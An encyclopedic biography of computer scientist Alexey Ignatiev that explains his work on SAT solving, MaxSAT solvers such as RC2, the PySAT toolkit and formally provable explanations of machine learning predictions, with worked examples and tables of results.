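# Alexey Ignatiev: from SAT solving to formal explanations of machine learning models

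## Education, posts and collaborators

Alexey Ignatiev is a computer scientist at Monash University in Melbourne, Australia. He works on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. He also works on formal explainable AI, which uses automated reasoning to prove that an explanation of a machine learning model's prediction is correct. This work grew out of his work on SAT and uses SAT solvers and related programs to do the proving.

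The proofs matter because people such as doctors and loan officers may use an explanation to decide whether to trust a model's prediction, overrule it or report a fault. In *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), Joao Marques-Silva argues that many explanation methods offer no formal guarantees and can produce wrong results, and he calls rigour "paramount in high-stakes uses of AI". He is Ignatiev's former supervisor and most frequent co-author, and a founder of the approach he recommends.

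### SAT, solvers and classifiers

A SAT problem starts from variables that can each be true or false. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik set out the standard notation in the *Handbook of Satisfiability*. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". For example, the formula with clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z" is satisfiable, because setting y and z to true satisfies all three. If a fourth clause, "not z", is added, no assignment satisfies all four. With z false, the third clause forces y to be false, and the first two clauses then need x to be both true and false.

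A SAT solver is a program that finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. Suppose it starts on the three-clause formula by setting y to false. The first clause then forces x to be true, and the second clause fails. An older solver would go back and try the other value. A modern one first identifies which choices caused the conflict and adds a clause that rules them out for the rest of the search, in this case the single literal y. This technique, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), extends DPLL, a backtracking procedure from the 1960s.

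A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and no known method solves every SAT problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the formula's length. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open and concerns the worst case. In practice, solvers can often handle real-world formulas with tens of thousands or even millions of variables, and Ignatiev's work has mostly depended on this.

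A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. The input consists of features, such as age or income, each with a domain of possible values. All combinations of those values make up the feature space. Marques-Silva writes the classifier as a function κ from the feature space to the set of classes. Given an input v and the predicted class c = κ(v), the task is to help a person understand why the model predicts c.

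One way to explain a prediction, used in formal explainable AI, is to find feature values of the input that guarantee the prediction whatever the other values are. For example, a loan model might check whether an applicant has a steady income, has debts and owns a home. It approves anyone who has a steady income and either has no debts or owns a home. If an applicant with a steady income, no debts and a home is approved, the income and the absence of debts together explain the approval, because it would stand even without the home. The income alone does not explain it, since someone with a steady income, debts and no home is rejected.

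This feature space has eight points, so you can check it by hand. For a realistic model, a solver does the check. It takes a logical encoding of the model and searches for an input that keeps the chosen feature values but gets a different class. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the explanation holds over the whole feature space. Heuristic explainers such as LIME and SHAP only sample the model's behaviour, so they can miss such an input.

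### Irkutsk

Ignatiev trained in Siberia. He received an MSc in applied mathematics from Irkutsk State University in 2006, with a thesis on solving sets of logical equations, and a doctorate in 2010 (in Russian terms, candidate of physico-mathematical sciences). Alexander Semenov supervised both. According to Ignatiev's curriculum vitae of April 2025, he worked as a software engineer at Delcam plc in Irkutsk in 2007 and 2008. From 2009 to 2012 he was a researcher at the Institute for System Dynamics and Control Theory, part of the Siberian Branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

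Sources differ on which institution Ignatiev's doctorate came from. His curriculum vitae names the institute, while Monash University's research portal names Irkutsk State University and gives an award date of 19 November 2010. He did the work at the institute. His home page also names it (under its fuller name, the Matrosov Institute), he held a research post there at the time, and *Algorithms using ROBDD as a base for Boolean constraints* (Ignatiev and Semenov, 2010) gives it as the address. The university may have hosted the defence, since candidates in Russia need not defend where they work, but this is a guess.

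The thesis was called "Methods of inverting discrete functions with the use of binary decision diagrams". A discrete function, in this sense, turns one string of bits into another, and a program can compute it quickly. *About convergence of a hybrid SAT+ROBDD-derivation* (Semenov and Ignatiev, 2012) defines the inversion problem: given the program for a function fₙ on n-bit inputs and a value y that the function can produce, find any x with fₙ(x) = y. No algorithm does this in polynomial time for every such function unless P equals NP.

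Ciphers are the obvious test case, because their designers want functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. A key stream generator stretches a short secret key into a long stream of bits that hides a message. An attacker who has part of the stream can recover the key by inverting the generator. To attack the problem with SAT, one translates the program into a formula with variables for the input bits, the output bits and the steps between them, then sets the output variables to the observed values and runs a solver. Any satisfying assignment contains an input x that produces the observed output. Once the n input variables have values, the solver can derive all the others by routine deduction. SAT researchers call a set of variables with this property a strong backdoor.

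Ignatiev worked on reducing the solver's memory use. CDCL adds clauses as it runs, and they accumulate during a long search. A binary decision diagram is a more compact way to store a Boolean function. It is a graph in which each node tests one variable, its branches lead to further tests, and each path ends in true or false. The reduced ordered version (ROBDD) tests variables in the same order on every path and merges identical parts. Ignat'ev, Semenov and colleagues (2009), in *A hybrid approach (SAT+ROBDD) to cryptanalysis of stream encryption systems*, described a solver for parallel computers that used ROBDDs to store its search history in less memory. The test problems were key stream generators.

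A solver's standard operations work on clauses, so they can't be applied directly to a history stored as a diagram. Ignatiev and Semenov therefore developed diagram versions of the basic steps, including assigning a variable, detecting a forced value and learning from a conflict. They gave the computational complexity of each algorithm and added a new algorithm for changing a diagram's variable order. In June 2011, Ignatiev presented the hybrid method at SAT 2011 in Ann Arbor, the field's main international conference, in a paper written with Semenov, *DPLL+ROBDD Derivation Applied to Inversion of Some Cryptographic Functions*.

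Decision diagrams soon stopped being central to Ignatiev's research, though he lists two later papers with Semenov's group, one from 2018 on cryptographic attacks that use backdoors and one from 2021 on estimating how hard a SAT problem is. The general method carried over from inversion to explanation. Both involve turning a program into a formula and having a solver search the program's possible inputs. In inversion, the solver looks for an input that gives a fixed output, while in explanation, some of the input is fixed and the solver looks for a way to get a different output.

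### Lisbon

Ignatiev moved to Portugal in 2012 as a postdoctoral researcher, two years after earning his doctorate elsewhere, and became known while working in Lisbon. He lists two postdoctoral posts there, at the research institute INESC-ID from 2012 to 2016 and at the Faculty of Sciences of the University of Lisbon from 2016 to 2019, followed by a short period as a researcher at the same faculty in 2019.

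Ignatiev changed affiliation in the middle of this period, following his supervisor, Marques-Silva. Marques-Silva's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) dates his own move from INESC-ID to the Faculty of Sciences to December 2015, and his departure for Toulouse to September 2019, the year Ignatiev left for Australia.

Marques-Silva had built GRASP, one of the first SAT solvers to learn clauses from conflicts, with Karem Sakallah. In 2009 he received the CAV Award for his part in developing high-performance SAT solvers, according to the speaker's biography for his *Trustable Explainable AI*. Ignatiev knew this work before he came to Lisbon. *Use of binary decision diagrams in the problems of discrete functions inversing* (2009), which he wrote with Semenov and Hmelnov, cites the GRASP paper. Marques-Silva is now a research professor at the Catalan institution ICREA and the University of Lleida.

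Antonio Morgado worked on MaxSAT, the optimisation version of SAT, in which some clauses are compulsory and the solver satisfies as many of the rest as it can. He was first author of a 2013 survey of MaxSAT algorithms and of the 2014 paper describing MSCG, a MaxSAT solver he wrote with Ignatiev and Marques-Silva. The three later wrote PySAT, a Python toolkit for programming with SAT solvers, and RC2, a MaxSAT solver that won prizes at the annual MaxSAT Evaluation.

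Ignatiev's publications turn to machine learning from 2018, when Nina Narodytska first appears as a co-author. According to TU Wien's *Nina Narodytska*, she is a researcher at VMware Research with a doctorate from the University of New South Wales, and her work combines formal methods with machine learning, including the verification of models. She had already co-written work on verifying binarized neural networks, which are easy to translate into SAT because their weights and activations take only two values. Formal explanation needs the same kind of translation. Her first papers with Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used SAT to learn small decision trees and rule sets. In 2019 the three of them introduced abductive explanations, the "enough by themselves" kind in the loan example, for machine learning models in general.

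It is hard to tell from the outside how much of this work is Ignatiev's own. The dblp bibliographic record *Alexey Ignatiev* listed 66 journal and conference papers in June 2024. Marques-Silva co-authored 58 of them, and Ignatiev is the sole author of only one, an early-career overview from 2020.

### Monash

Ignatiev joined Monash in 2019 as a Senior Lecturer in the optimisation group of the Faculty of Information Technology, and became an Associate Professor in 2025. In March 2026 the university's portal still listed him as a Senior Lecturer, but the portal is out of date. Its biography matches an older version of his home page almost word for word, and the current version gives his new title.

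His closest collaborator at Monash is Peter Stuckey, who came from the University of Melbourne and whom Monash University introduced as a "world-renowned expert in constraint programming". Like SAT solving, constraint programming (CP) searches for values that meet a set of conditions, but its variables can range over numbers or other finite domains, and its conditions can be richer than clauses, such as a requirement that no two tasks overlap. Stuckey works on the design of MiniZinc, a language for describing such problems, and on solvers that use lazy clause generation (LCG), according to MiniZinc's *Peter J. Stuckey*. LCG brings clause learning from SAT into constraint programming, and researchers at TU Delft call it "a major breakthrough for CP solving". An LCG solver has to maintain both a SAT view and a constraint view of the problem, so it draws on both men's specialities. In 2025 they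 published *Towards Modern and Modular SAT for LCG* with Jip Dekker and Allen Zhong, and the four also had a one-year project on Huub, a new LCG solver.

Jinqiang Yu, a student, was first author of six papers published between 2020 and 2024, all co-written with Ignatiev and Stuckey. The first, on computing the smallest possible sets of decision rules, won a best paper award at the constraint programming conference CP 2020. Later papers turned to explanation, covering how background knowledge about the data changes an explanation, how to measure each feature's importance formally, and how to explain software that predicts which code changes will introduce defects. The paper on defect prediction, co-written with the software engineering researchers Michael Fu and Chakkrit Tantithamthavorn, applied formal explanation in a practical setting outside the SAT community.

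Two larger grants support Ignatiev's recent work. Both are for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds HARNESS (Hierarchical Abstractions and Reasoning for Neuro-Symbolic Systems), which runs from June 2023 to February 2027. Hamid Rezatofighi leads the project, and Ignatiev is one of its thirteen investigators. Eight of the thirteen, including Ignatiev, co-wrote a 2025 paper on NEUSIS, a system that combines perception, reasoning and planning for drones on search missions.

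The Australian Research Council grant, "Formal Explainability for Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence", is much closer to his own interests. It runs from February 2025 to February 2028, and Monash University lists only two investigators, Stuckey (the lead) and Ignatiev.

Ignatiev has also helped organise the SAT community's annual conference. He was workshop co-chair in 2024, and he and Stefan Szeider edited the 730-page proceedings of the 2026 edition, published as Ignatiev and Szeider (2026), *LIPIcs, Volume 377, SAT 2026, Complete Volume*. The organisers scheduled SAT 2026 for 20–23 July at the University Institute of Lisbon. Marques-Silva was an invited speaker, on the use of SAT solvers to explain machine learning models.

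## Solving problems with SAT solvers: MaxSAT, RC2 and PySAT

A SAT solver determines whether a formula is satisfiable, but many practical problems require more, such as finding the best solution or the smallest set of causes. In Lisbon, Ignatiev worked on these harder problems using algorithms that repeatedly call a SAT solver, which is known in this role as a SAT oracle. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2018) point out in *PySAT* that the oracle returns more than a yes or no. It also returns a satisfying assignment if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the formula's clauses that cannot all be true together. The algorithm uses this information to choose its next call to the solver.

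The core that a solver returns may contain unnecessary clauses, which a simple loop can remove. The loop leaves out one clause at a time and calls the solver on the rest. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, the loop drops the clause; otherwise it puts the clause back. For example, no assignment satisfies the four clauses from the earlier example ("x or y", "not x or y", "not y or z" and "not z"). If "w or x" is added as a fifth clause, the loop removes only that one. A core of m clauses takes m solver calls. Ignatiev and his co-authors later used much the same loop to find abductive explanations, with feature values in place of clauses.

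The program adds an extra variable, called a selector, to every clause, and switches clauses on or off by telling the solver which selectors to assume true. This way, the program does not have to rebuild the formula for each call, and the solver can keep what it learned in earlier calls.

### MaxSAT and core-guided solving

Justus, Berg and colleagues (2026) define a MaxSAT instance as a set of hard clauses and a set of soft clauses, where each soft clause has a positive weight. A solution must satisfy every hard clause, and its cost is the total weight of the soft clauses it leaves false. The task is to find a solution of minimum cost. If all the weights are 1, the instance is unweighted and the cost is the number of false soft clauses.

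Software installation is a typical application. The hard clauses encode which packages depend on or exclude each other, and the soft clauses encode what the user would like installed. In 2014, Ignatiev, Mikoláš Janota and Marques-Silva published a paper on optimisation in package managers.

One way to solve MaxSAT is to find any solution, then repeatedly use the oracle to find a better one until none exists. The last solution found is optimal. However, according to *TT-Open-WBO-Inc* (Nadel, 2025), searching for a better solution requires a constraint over all the soft clauses, and this constraint can be too large to handle.

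Core-guided algorithms approach the optimum from below. They first call the SAT solver on all the hard and soft clauses. If no assignment satisfies them all, the solver returns a core, and any solution must leave at least one soft clause in that core false. In the unweighted case, the algorithm therefore adds 1 to its lower bound on the number of false soft clauses. It then relaxes the core to allow at most one of its soft clauses to be false, and calls the solver again. The first assignment the solver finds is optimal because it matches a lower bound that the algorithm has already proved. In the weighted case, the bound is on the total weight of the false soft clauses. It rises by the smallest weight in the core, and the heavier clauses remain as soft clauses with their weight reduced by that amount.

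The documentation of PySAT, the group's Python toolkit, has a small example for RC2, their core-guided solver. The example uses three variables, here called a, b and c. The hard clauses are "not a or not b", "not a or not c" and "not b or not c", so at most one variable can be true. The three soft clauses are "a", "b" and "c", each with weight 1.

RC2's first call fails, and the solver returns a core with two soft clauses, say a and b. The bound rises to 1, and RC2 replaces the two clauses with the weaker constraint that at most one of them be false. The second call also fails because, if c is true, the hard clauses make both a and b false, which violates this constraint. The second core therefore consists of the soft clause c and the constraint, and the bound rises to 2. RC2 then relaxes the constraint, and the third call succeeds with c true and a and b false, so the optimum is 2.

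This algorithm differs from others by turning the counting constraint from the first core into a soft constraint, which can appear in later cores and be relaxed again. The name RC2 is therefore short for "relaxable cardinality constraints", where a cardinality constraint limits how many items in a set may be true.

RC2 also has a shortcut, which the command in the example does not switch on. Before the main loop, RC2 can set each soft clause to true in turn and check, by routine deduction alone, which other soft clauses become false. In the example, making any one of a, b and c true immediately forces the other two to be false, so at most one of the three soft clauses can hold and at least two must fail. RC2 adds 2 to its lower bound on the number of failed soft clauses and replaces the three with a single one, "a or b or c". The next call succeeds. In general, if at most one of n soft clauses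 can hold, at least n − 1 must fail, so for a hundred mutually exclusive clauses the shortcut raises the bound by 99 before the search for cores begins. It can miss some exclusions, since routine deduction doesn't find every consequence of a formula.

Other solvers took up the idea. In the solver descriptions in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (Bacchus, Järvisalo and Martins, 2019), Marek Piotrów writes that UWrMaxSat bases its version on RC2's code, and the developers of Open-WBO describe theirs as similar to RC2's. Fahiem Bacchus's rival solver MaxHS also detects such sets, but he reports that encoding them as a single clause does not always improve performance.

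### From MSCG to RC2

Other researchers developed most of RC2's algorithm before RC2 existed. It is based on OLL, which Benjamin Andres and colleagues published in 2012 for a different kind of logic solver. Morgado, Carmine Dodaro and Marques-Silva adapted OLL to MaxSAT in 2014. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva implemented that version in an earlier solver, MSCG, and RC2 is a new implementation of it in Python.

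Both solvers did well in the MaxSAT Evaluation, the field's regular comparison of solvers on shared test problems. The placings below come from Ignatiev's curriculum vitae.

| Year | Solver | Categories | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MSCG | Industrial: plain, partial, weighted (portfolio solvers excluded) | 4th, 3rd, 2nd |
| 2015 | MSCG | Plain industrial, partial crafted, weighted industrial | 1st, 2nd, 1st |
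| 2016 | MSCG | Plain industrial, weighted industrial | 1st, 2nd |
| 2018 | RC2 | Complete: unweighted, weighted | 1st, 1st |
| 2019 | RC2 | Complete: unweighted, weighted | 1st, 1st |
| 2020 | RC2 | Top-k: unweighted, weighted | 1st, 1st |

Partial instances include hard clauses, which plain ones lack. Industrial instances come from applications, while crafted ones are designed as tests. From 2017 the organisers no longer distinguished between the two. Solvers in the complete categories must prove their answer optimal, and in 2019 they had an hour for each instance. A portfolio solver chooses among several existing solvers.

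The evaluation doesn't award medals, although Ignatiev's curriculum vitae calls RC2's first places "gold". The organisers, Bacchus and colleagues, write that they declare no winners because they see it as an evaluation and not a competition. RC2 did rank first, which PySAT's documentation calls surprising because the authors had meant RC2 to demonstrate what one could write with the toolkit.

The 2020 result was in a new, smaller track, where solvers had to find the 10 best solutions and then the 50 best, each leaving a different set of soft clauses false. Martins, Järvisalo and colleagues (2020), in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2020*, report that a version of RC2 came first in every setting, sometimes narrowly. On the weighted top-10 problems, it scored 0.897 and MaxHS scored 0.891, where 1 would mean finding every solution requested.

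RC2 had already lost its lead in the main tracks. MaxHS solved 430 of the 576 unweighted instances, compared with 409 for RC2, and UWrMaxSat solved 436 of the 600 weighted instances, compared with 417 for RC2. EvalMaxSAT, which also overtook RC2 in the unweighted track, uses similar techniques to RC2, according to Martins and colleagues.

RC2 was not among the six exact solvers listed in MaxSAT Evaluation (2023) ("exact" is the newer word for "complete"). By then, many solvers ran integer linear programming, a general optimisation method, before starting their SAT-based search. In 2024, CASHWMaxSAT took the top two places in the exact weighted category, according to Pan (2025), in *An Efficient Core-Guided Solver for Weighted Partial MaxSAT*. The evaluation skipped 2025, as Nadel notes. Berg (2026), in *The MaxSAT Evaluation 2026*, called for entries to a 2026 edition, with results to be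 presented at SAT 2026.

So RC2 no longer leads, but core-guided solving is still competitive, and OLL is still a standard of comparison. Bonacina, Levy and Liberal (2026) tested a new core-guided algorithm, CSimple, against OLL. CSimple did better on industrial instances from the 2024 evaluation, but across all their tests the ranking depended on the structure of the problems.

### PySAT

By 2018 the Lisbon group and its collaborators had written more than a dozen tools that used SAT oracles, mostly in low-level languages such as C++. Programs in these languages run fast but take a long time to write, and Ignatiev and colleagues describe them as error-prone and hard to change. PySAT lets a researcher write the outer algorithm in Python while still using the original compiled SAT solver. The loop for shrinking a core, for example, takes about ten lines of Python, and the researcher can switch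 solvers by changing a name in the code.

PySAT also translates common constraints into clauses. The obvious way to state that at most one of n variables is true is to write a clause for every pair, as in the RC2 example. That takes n(n − 1)/2 clauses, or 4,950 for a hundred variables. More compact encodings add variables and are tedious to program correctly. The 2018 version offered nine encodings and six solvers. Later versions accept arbitrary Boolean formulas and convert them to clauses automatically, which helps people who know their problem but not SAT.

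Python runs more slowly than C++, but RC2 is good evidence that the loss of speed can be small. *RC2* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2019) presents the solver, which is written in Python and had come first in both main categories a year earlier. The loss can be small because the compiled SAT solver does the hardest part of the search. PySAT spread well beyond the group. According to *Towards Universally Accessible SAT Technology* (Ignatiev, Tan and Karamanos, 2024), the Python Package Index, the main public repository of Python software, included PySAT in the top 1% of its packages by downloads in 2021 and named it a critical project.

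The same paper tests a PySAT feature for constraints that are awkward to express as clauses. A user can write a separate engine for these constraints in Python and attach it to the solver CaDiCaL. The engine follows the solver's assignments as they happen and reports any values that its constraints force. The test used such an engine for constraints that limit how many of a set of literals can be true. Of 1,000 randomly generated systems of these constraints over 20 variables, the 911 that had a solution were kept. The task was to list every solution within ten minutes, and there could be more than a million.

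CaDiCaL finished all 911 systems with the Python engine attached, taking at most 20.27 seconds on each. When a standard encoding was used to translate the constraints into clauses instead, CaDiCaL ran out of time on 28. The experiment compares two ways to represent a constraint. It doesn't measure how much Python slows the solver, which would require testing the same engine in C++. The problems were also small and random. The results do show that an engine in Python can be fast enough to be worth writing, which was the experiment's only aim.

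Jabs (2025), in *RustSAT*, measures more directly how much Python slows PySAT down. RustSAT is a similar toolkit for Rust, a compiled language. Jabs used RustSAT, PySAT and a custom C++ program to list up to 1,000 solutions of one formula, all with the same SAT solver. RustSAT was more than three times as fast as PySAT and about as fast as the C++ program. The test covered only one formula, and listing solutions probably suits Python badly because the program switches between Python and the solver for every solution. Jabs accepts that PySAT is competitive in many cases. He also found that PySAT's version of the totalizer, a popular encoding, produces more clauses than necessary because of how it is designed, not because it uses Python.

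Ignatiev's recent work with Stuckey's group applies the idea of attached engines to constraint programming. Their LCG solver, Huub, connects its constraint engines to a SAT solver through IPASIR-UP, the interface on which PySAT modelled its own. Older LCG solvers tend to have a particular SAT solver built in. The shared interface lets Huub's developers switch to a better SAT solver when one appears.

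### Abduction by hitting sets

Ignatiev worked on explanation before he worked on machine learning, through a problem called propositional abduction. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its possible causes. The input is a formula T describing how things work, a set H of hypotheses and an observation M. An explanation is a subset E of H that is consistent with T and, together with T, implies M. Usually the goal is to find the explanation with the fewest hypotheses or the lowest total weight. This is harder than SAT, because the algorithm has to find E and also prove that M is true whenever T and E are.

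*Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016), by Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, improved a recent method that proposes a candidate explanation and then uses a SAT oracle to look for a counterexample. A counterexample is an assignment in which T and the candidate hold but M does not. Any true explanation must include at least one hypothesis that is false in the counterexample, since otherwise all of its hypotheses would be true there and M would still be false. The method therefore collects the set of hypotheses that are false in each counterexample. The next candidate is a smallest hitting set, meaning a smallest set that shares an element with every set collected so far.

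Suppose rain makes the grass wet, and so does the sprinkler if the tap is open. The hypotheses are rain, sprinkler and tap, and the observation is wet grass.

1. The first candidate is the empty set. The oracle finds a counterexample in which the sprinkler is on, the tap is closed, there is no rain and the grass is dry. The explanation must therefore include rain or tap.
2. The next candidate might be tap alone. The oracle finds a case with the tap open, the sprinkler off and no rain, so the explanation must also include rain or sprinkler.
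3. The smallest set that meets both requirements is rain alone. The oracle finds no counterexample, and rain is consistent with T, so it is a smallest explanation.

The algorithm never has to list all the sets in advance, which is why the hitting sets are called "implicit". MaxHS solves MaxSAT in a similar way, with cores as the sets to hit.

To explain a classifier's prediction, one can let T be a logical encoding of the classifier, H the feature values of the input and M the predicted class. A smallest E is then a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. In their 2018 talk on PySAT, Ignatiev and colleagues listed both explainable AI and propositional abduction as uses of SAT oracles.

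## Explanations that can be proved

In the loan example, the steady income and the absence of debts form an abductive explanation, meaning a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Marques-Silva states the guarantee as a formula. For a classifier κ with feature space 𝔽 and an input v, a set X of features guarantees the prediction κ(v) if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

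In words, the condition is that every input that matches v on the features in X gets the same class as v. The full set of features always meets this condition, since only v matches v on every feature. X is an abductive explanation if it meets the condition and no smaller subset of it does.

One input can have several minimal abductive explanations of different sizes, so a minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest. The hitting-set method from 2016 can find the smallest, but finding any one minimal explanation takes much less computation.

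### The deletion algorithm

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018), presented at AAAI in 2019, describes an algorithm that finds an explanation by deletion, using much the same loop that shrinks an unsatisfiable core. The algorithm starts with all the input's feature values fixed and frees them one at a time. If the oracle finds an input that keeps the remaining fixed values but gets a different class, the algorithm fixes the feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free.

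One pass over the features is enough, because if the prediction depends on a feature when many others are fixed, it still depends on that feature when fewer are fixed. An input with n features therefore takes n calls to the oracle, which can be any solver that can reason about an encoding of the model.

Their example is a model that takes two integers, a and b, and outputs 2 if both are 0 or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input a = 3, b = 2, the output is 1. If the algorithm frees a first, the oracle proves that the output stays 1, because b is still 2 and so the integers can't both be 0 or less. The algorithm then frees b as well, and the oracle finds a counterexample, such as a = 0, b = 0. The algorithm therefore fixes b again, and the explanation is "b = 2". If the algorithm frees b first instead, the explanation is "a = 3".

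Both explanations are correct, and only the order of deletion decides which one the user sees. When Ignatiev and his co-authors explained the classification of handwritten digits by freeing pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. They admit that such an explanation gives a user no reasonable hint about why the model chose that digit. Freeing the pixels farthest from the centre first gave better results.

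The condition "a = 3" is also narrower than necessary, since any positive value of a would work. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses both problems for models that combine many decision trees. The method gives each feature in the explanation a range of values, such as "a is at least 1", and searches for the explanation that covers as much of the feature space as possible.

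### Contrastive explanations and duality

Someone whose loan application fails may care less about why than about what would have to change. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of features that can alter the prediction if they are allowed to change:

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

In the integer example, changing only a or only b leaves the output at 1, so the only contrastive explanation is {a, b}.

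In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The integer example has two abductive explanations, {a} and {b}, and one contrastive explanation, {a, b}. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive one, and {a, b} is the only minimal set that shares an element with both {a} and {b}.

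Every abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the prediction could change while all the values that guarantee it stayed the same.

The full theorem comes from work on unsatisfiable formulas. The input's feature values are treated as soft clauses, and the statement that the model predicts some other class is treated as a hard constraint. These can't all be true together. A minimal core of the soft clauses is an abductive explanation, and a minimal set of soft clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable is a contrastive one. Raymond Reiter had already proved the duality in 1987, for diagnosing faulty systems, so the new proof is only a few lines long. In practice, this encoding lets existing algorithms for listing cores list explanations too.

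Ignatiev and colleagues used one to list every explanation of both kinds for six datasets. The models were boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. A prediction had an average of 1.8 abductive explanations in a dataset of online loans, but 59.2 in a dataset of German credit applicants. Listing all explanations of both kinds took an average of 0.1 to 17 seconds per input, depending on the dataset. A program that shows a German applicant only one explanation therefore leaves out, on average, dozens of equally valid ones.

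Contrastive explanations can also expose faults in a model. In another experiment, boosted trees learned to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real digit, many contrastive explanations were a single pixel near the edge of the image. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the model had learned to treat them as a sign of a fake.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had published a related duality in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. An adversarial example is an input close to the original that gets a different class. The paper defines an explanation for a class, rather than for a particular input, as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees that class whatever values the other features take. A counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees some other class. Every explanation must contradict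 every counterexample on at least one feature, because otherwise a single input could match both and would need two classes.

If you know all the explanations, you can work out all the counterexamples. The counterexample nearest to a given input, with any values it leaves out copied from that input, is an adversarial example. In the integer model, "a is positive" and "b is positive" are the explanations for output 1, and "a and b are both 0 or less" is the only counterexample. The adversarial example closest to a = 3, b = 2 is a = 0, b = 0.

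The small demonstration used a network that distinguished fives from sixes, and only a patch of 20 pixels could change. Any one black pixel in the patch guaranteed the answer "five", so the only counterexample was an all-white patch.

### The first experiments

The AAAI experiments used very small models. The 12 datasets had 9 to 32 features and at most 691 rows, and each neural network had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. Ignatiev and colleagues translated the networks into mixed integer linear programs, systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs, and a yes-or-no variable records which case applies.

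Explanations kept 60.5% of the features on average, ranging from 28.5% to 86.7% across the datasets. The average time per explanation was under a second on every dataset. The smallest explanations kept 52.6% on average, but that figure covers only nine datasets because the program could not finish the other three within half an hour each.

Images were much harder. The networks had 15 or 20 hidden neurons and only had to tell two digits apart, but each image has 784 pixels. One explanation took about 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of the pixels, or about 500, which hardly simplifies the image. The program did not find a smallest explanation for any image within an hour.

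### Ignatiev's argument for formal explanation

Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, his single-authored overview from 2020, argues that these methods are necessary as well as possible. His argument has five steps:

1. Many decisions rely on machine learning models, which sometimes fail catastrophically, reproduce bias or change their output after tiny changes to the input. People therefore need to understand, debug and perhaps repair them.
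2. Most explainers treat the model as a black box and explore its behaviour around one input. They can't capture all of the model's properties, so their explanations may be wrong.
3. A wrong explanation can make things worse, because a user who has already seen the model misbehave may then trust it even less.
4. A trustable explanation must hold over the entire feature space.
5. Reasoning over a logical encoding of the model produces explanations that do. The solver can also output a proof for others to check.

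He concludes that the logic-based approach to explainable AI (XAI) is "indispensable if trustable XAI is of concern". In the paper, his comments on the risks of AI don't go beyond the first step, and he proposes no policies.

The argument depends most on the fourth step. If you accept that step, the conclusion almost follows, because an explainer that only samples the feature space can miss a counterexample. Ignatiev acknowledges that his criticism of other explainers assumes this standard, but he offers little argument for it.

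The proof in the fifth step is about the encoding, so a mistake in the encoding can still produce a wrong explanation. In 2025, Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and two colleagues reported bugs in PyXAI, another formal explainer. CRIL, the French laboratory that develops PyXAI, lists examples from their paper involving tie-breaking and contrastive explanations of tree ensembles.

### The pit viper and the toad

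Ignatiev illustrates the second step with a model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree tests a single condition. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.055 | 0.008 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.285 | −0.055 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.184 | −0.055 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.195 | −0.055 |
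| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.055 | 0.109 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.311 | −0.054 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.029 | −0.044 |

A pit viper has a tail, a backbone and venom, and the answer to the other four questions is no. Reptile scores 0.029 and every other class scores below zero. Anchor, a heuristic explainer that produces rules, explains the prediction with four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. But a toad in the same dataset has the same four values, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model does not use two of the four features, hair and teeth.

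The proved explanation has six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. You can check it against the table. With these values, every class except reptile scores −0.054 or less, while reptile scores at least −0.044, even without venom. None of the six features can be dropped. Without the tail, for example, amphibian could score 0.008 and beat reptile if the animal has no venom. Another explanation of the same size has venom in place of the tail.

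### Testing LIME, SHAP and Anchor

One bad explanation could be an exception, so the group tested the explainers systematically. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) tests LIME and Anchor on five datasets, and Ignatiev's 2020 paper adds SHAP. For each dataset, the group trained boosted trees with 50 trees per class, explained the prediction for every distinct input, and used a solver to search the whole feature space for a counterexample to each explanation. The table gives the percentage of explanations that have a counterexample.

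| Dataset | What the model predicts | LIME | SHAP | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 80.5 |
| Lending | Whether an online loan turns out bad | 24.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| Recidivism | Reoffending after release from prison | 94.1 | 85.9 | 99.4 |
| Compas | Reoffending by criminal defendants | 71.9 | 60.4 | 84.4 |
| German | Good or bad credit risk | 85.3 | 63.0 | 99.7 |

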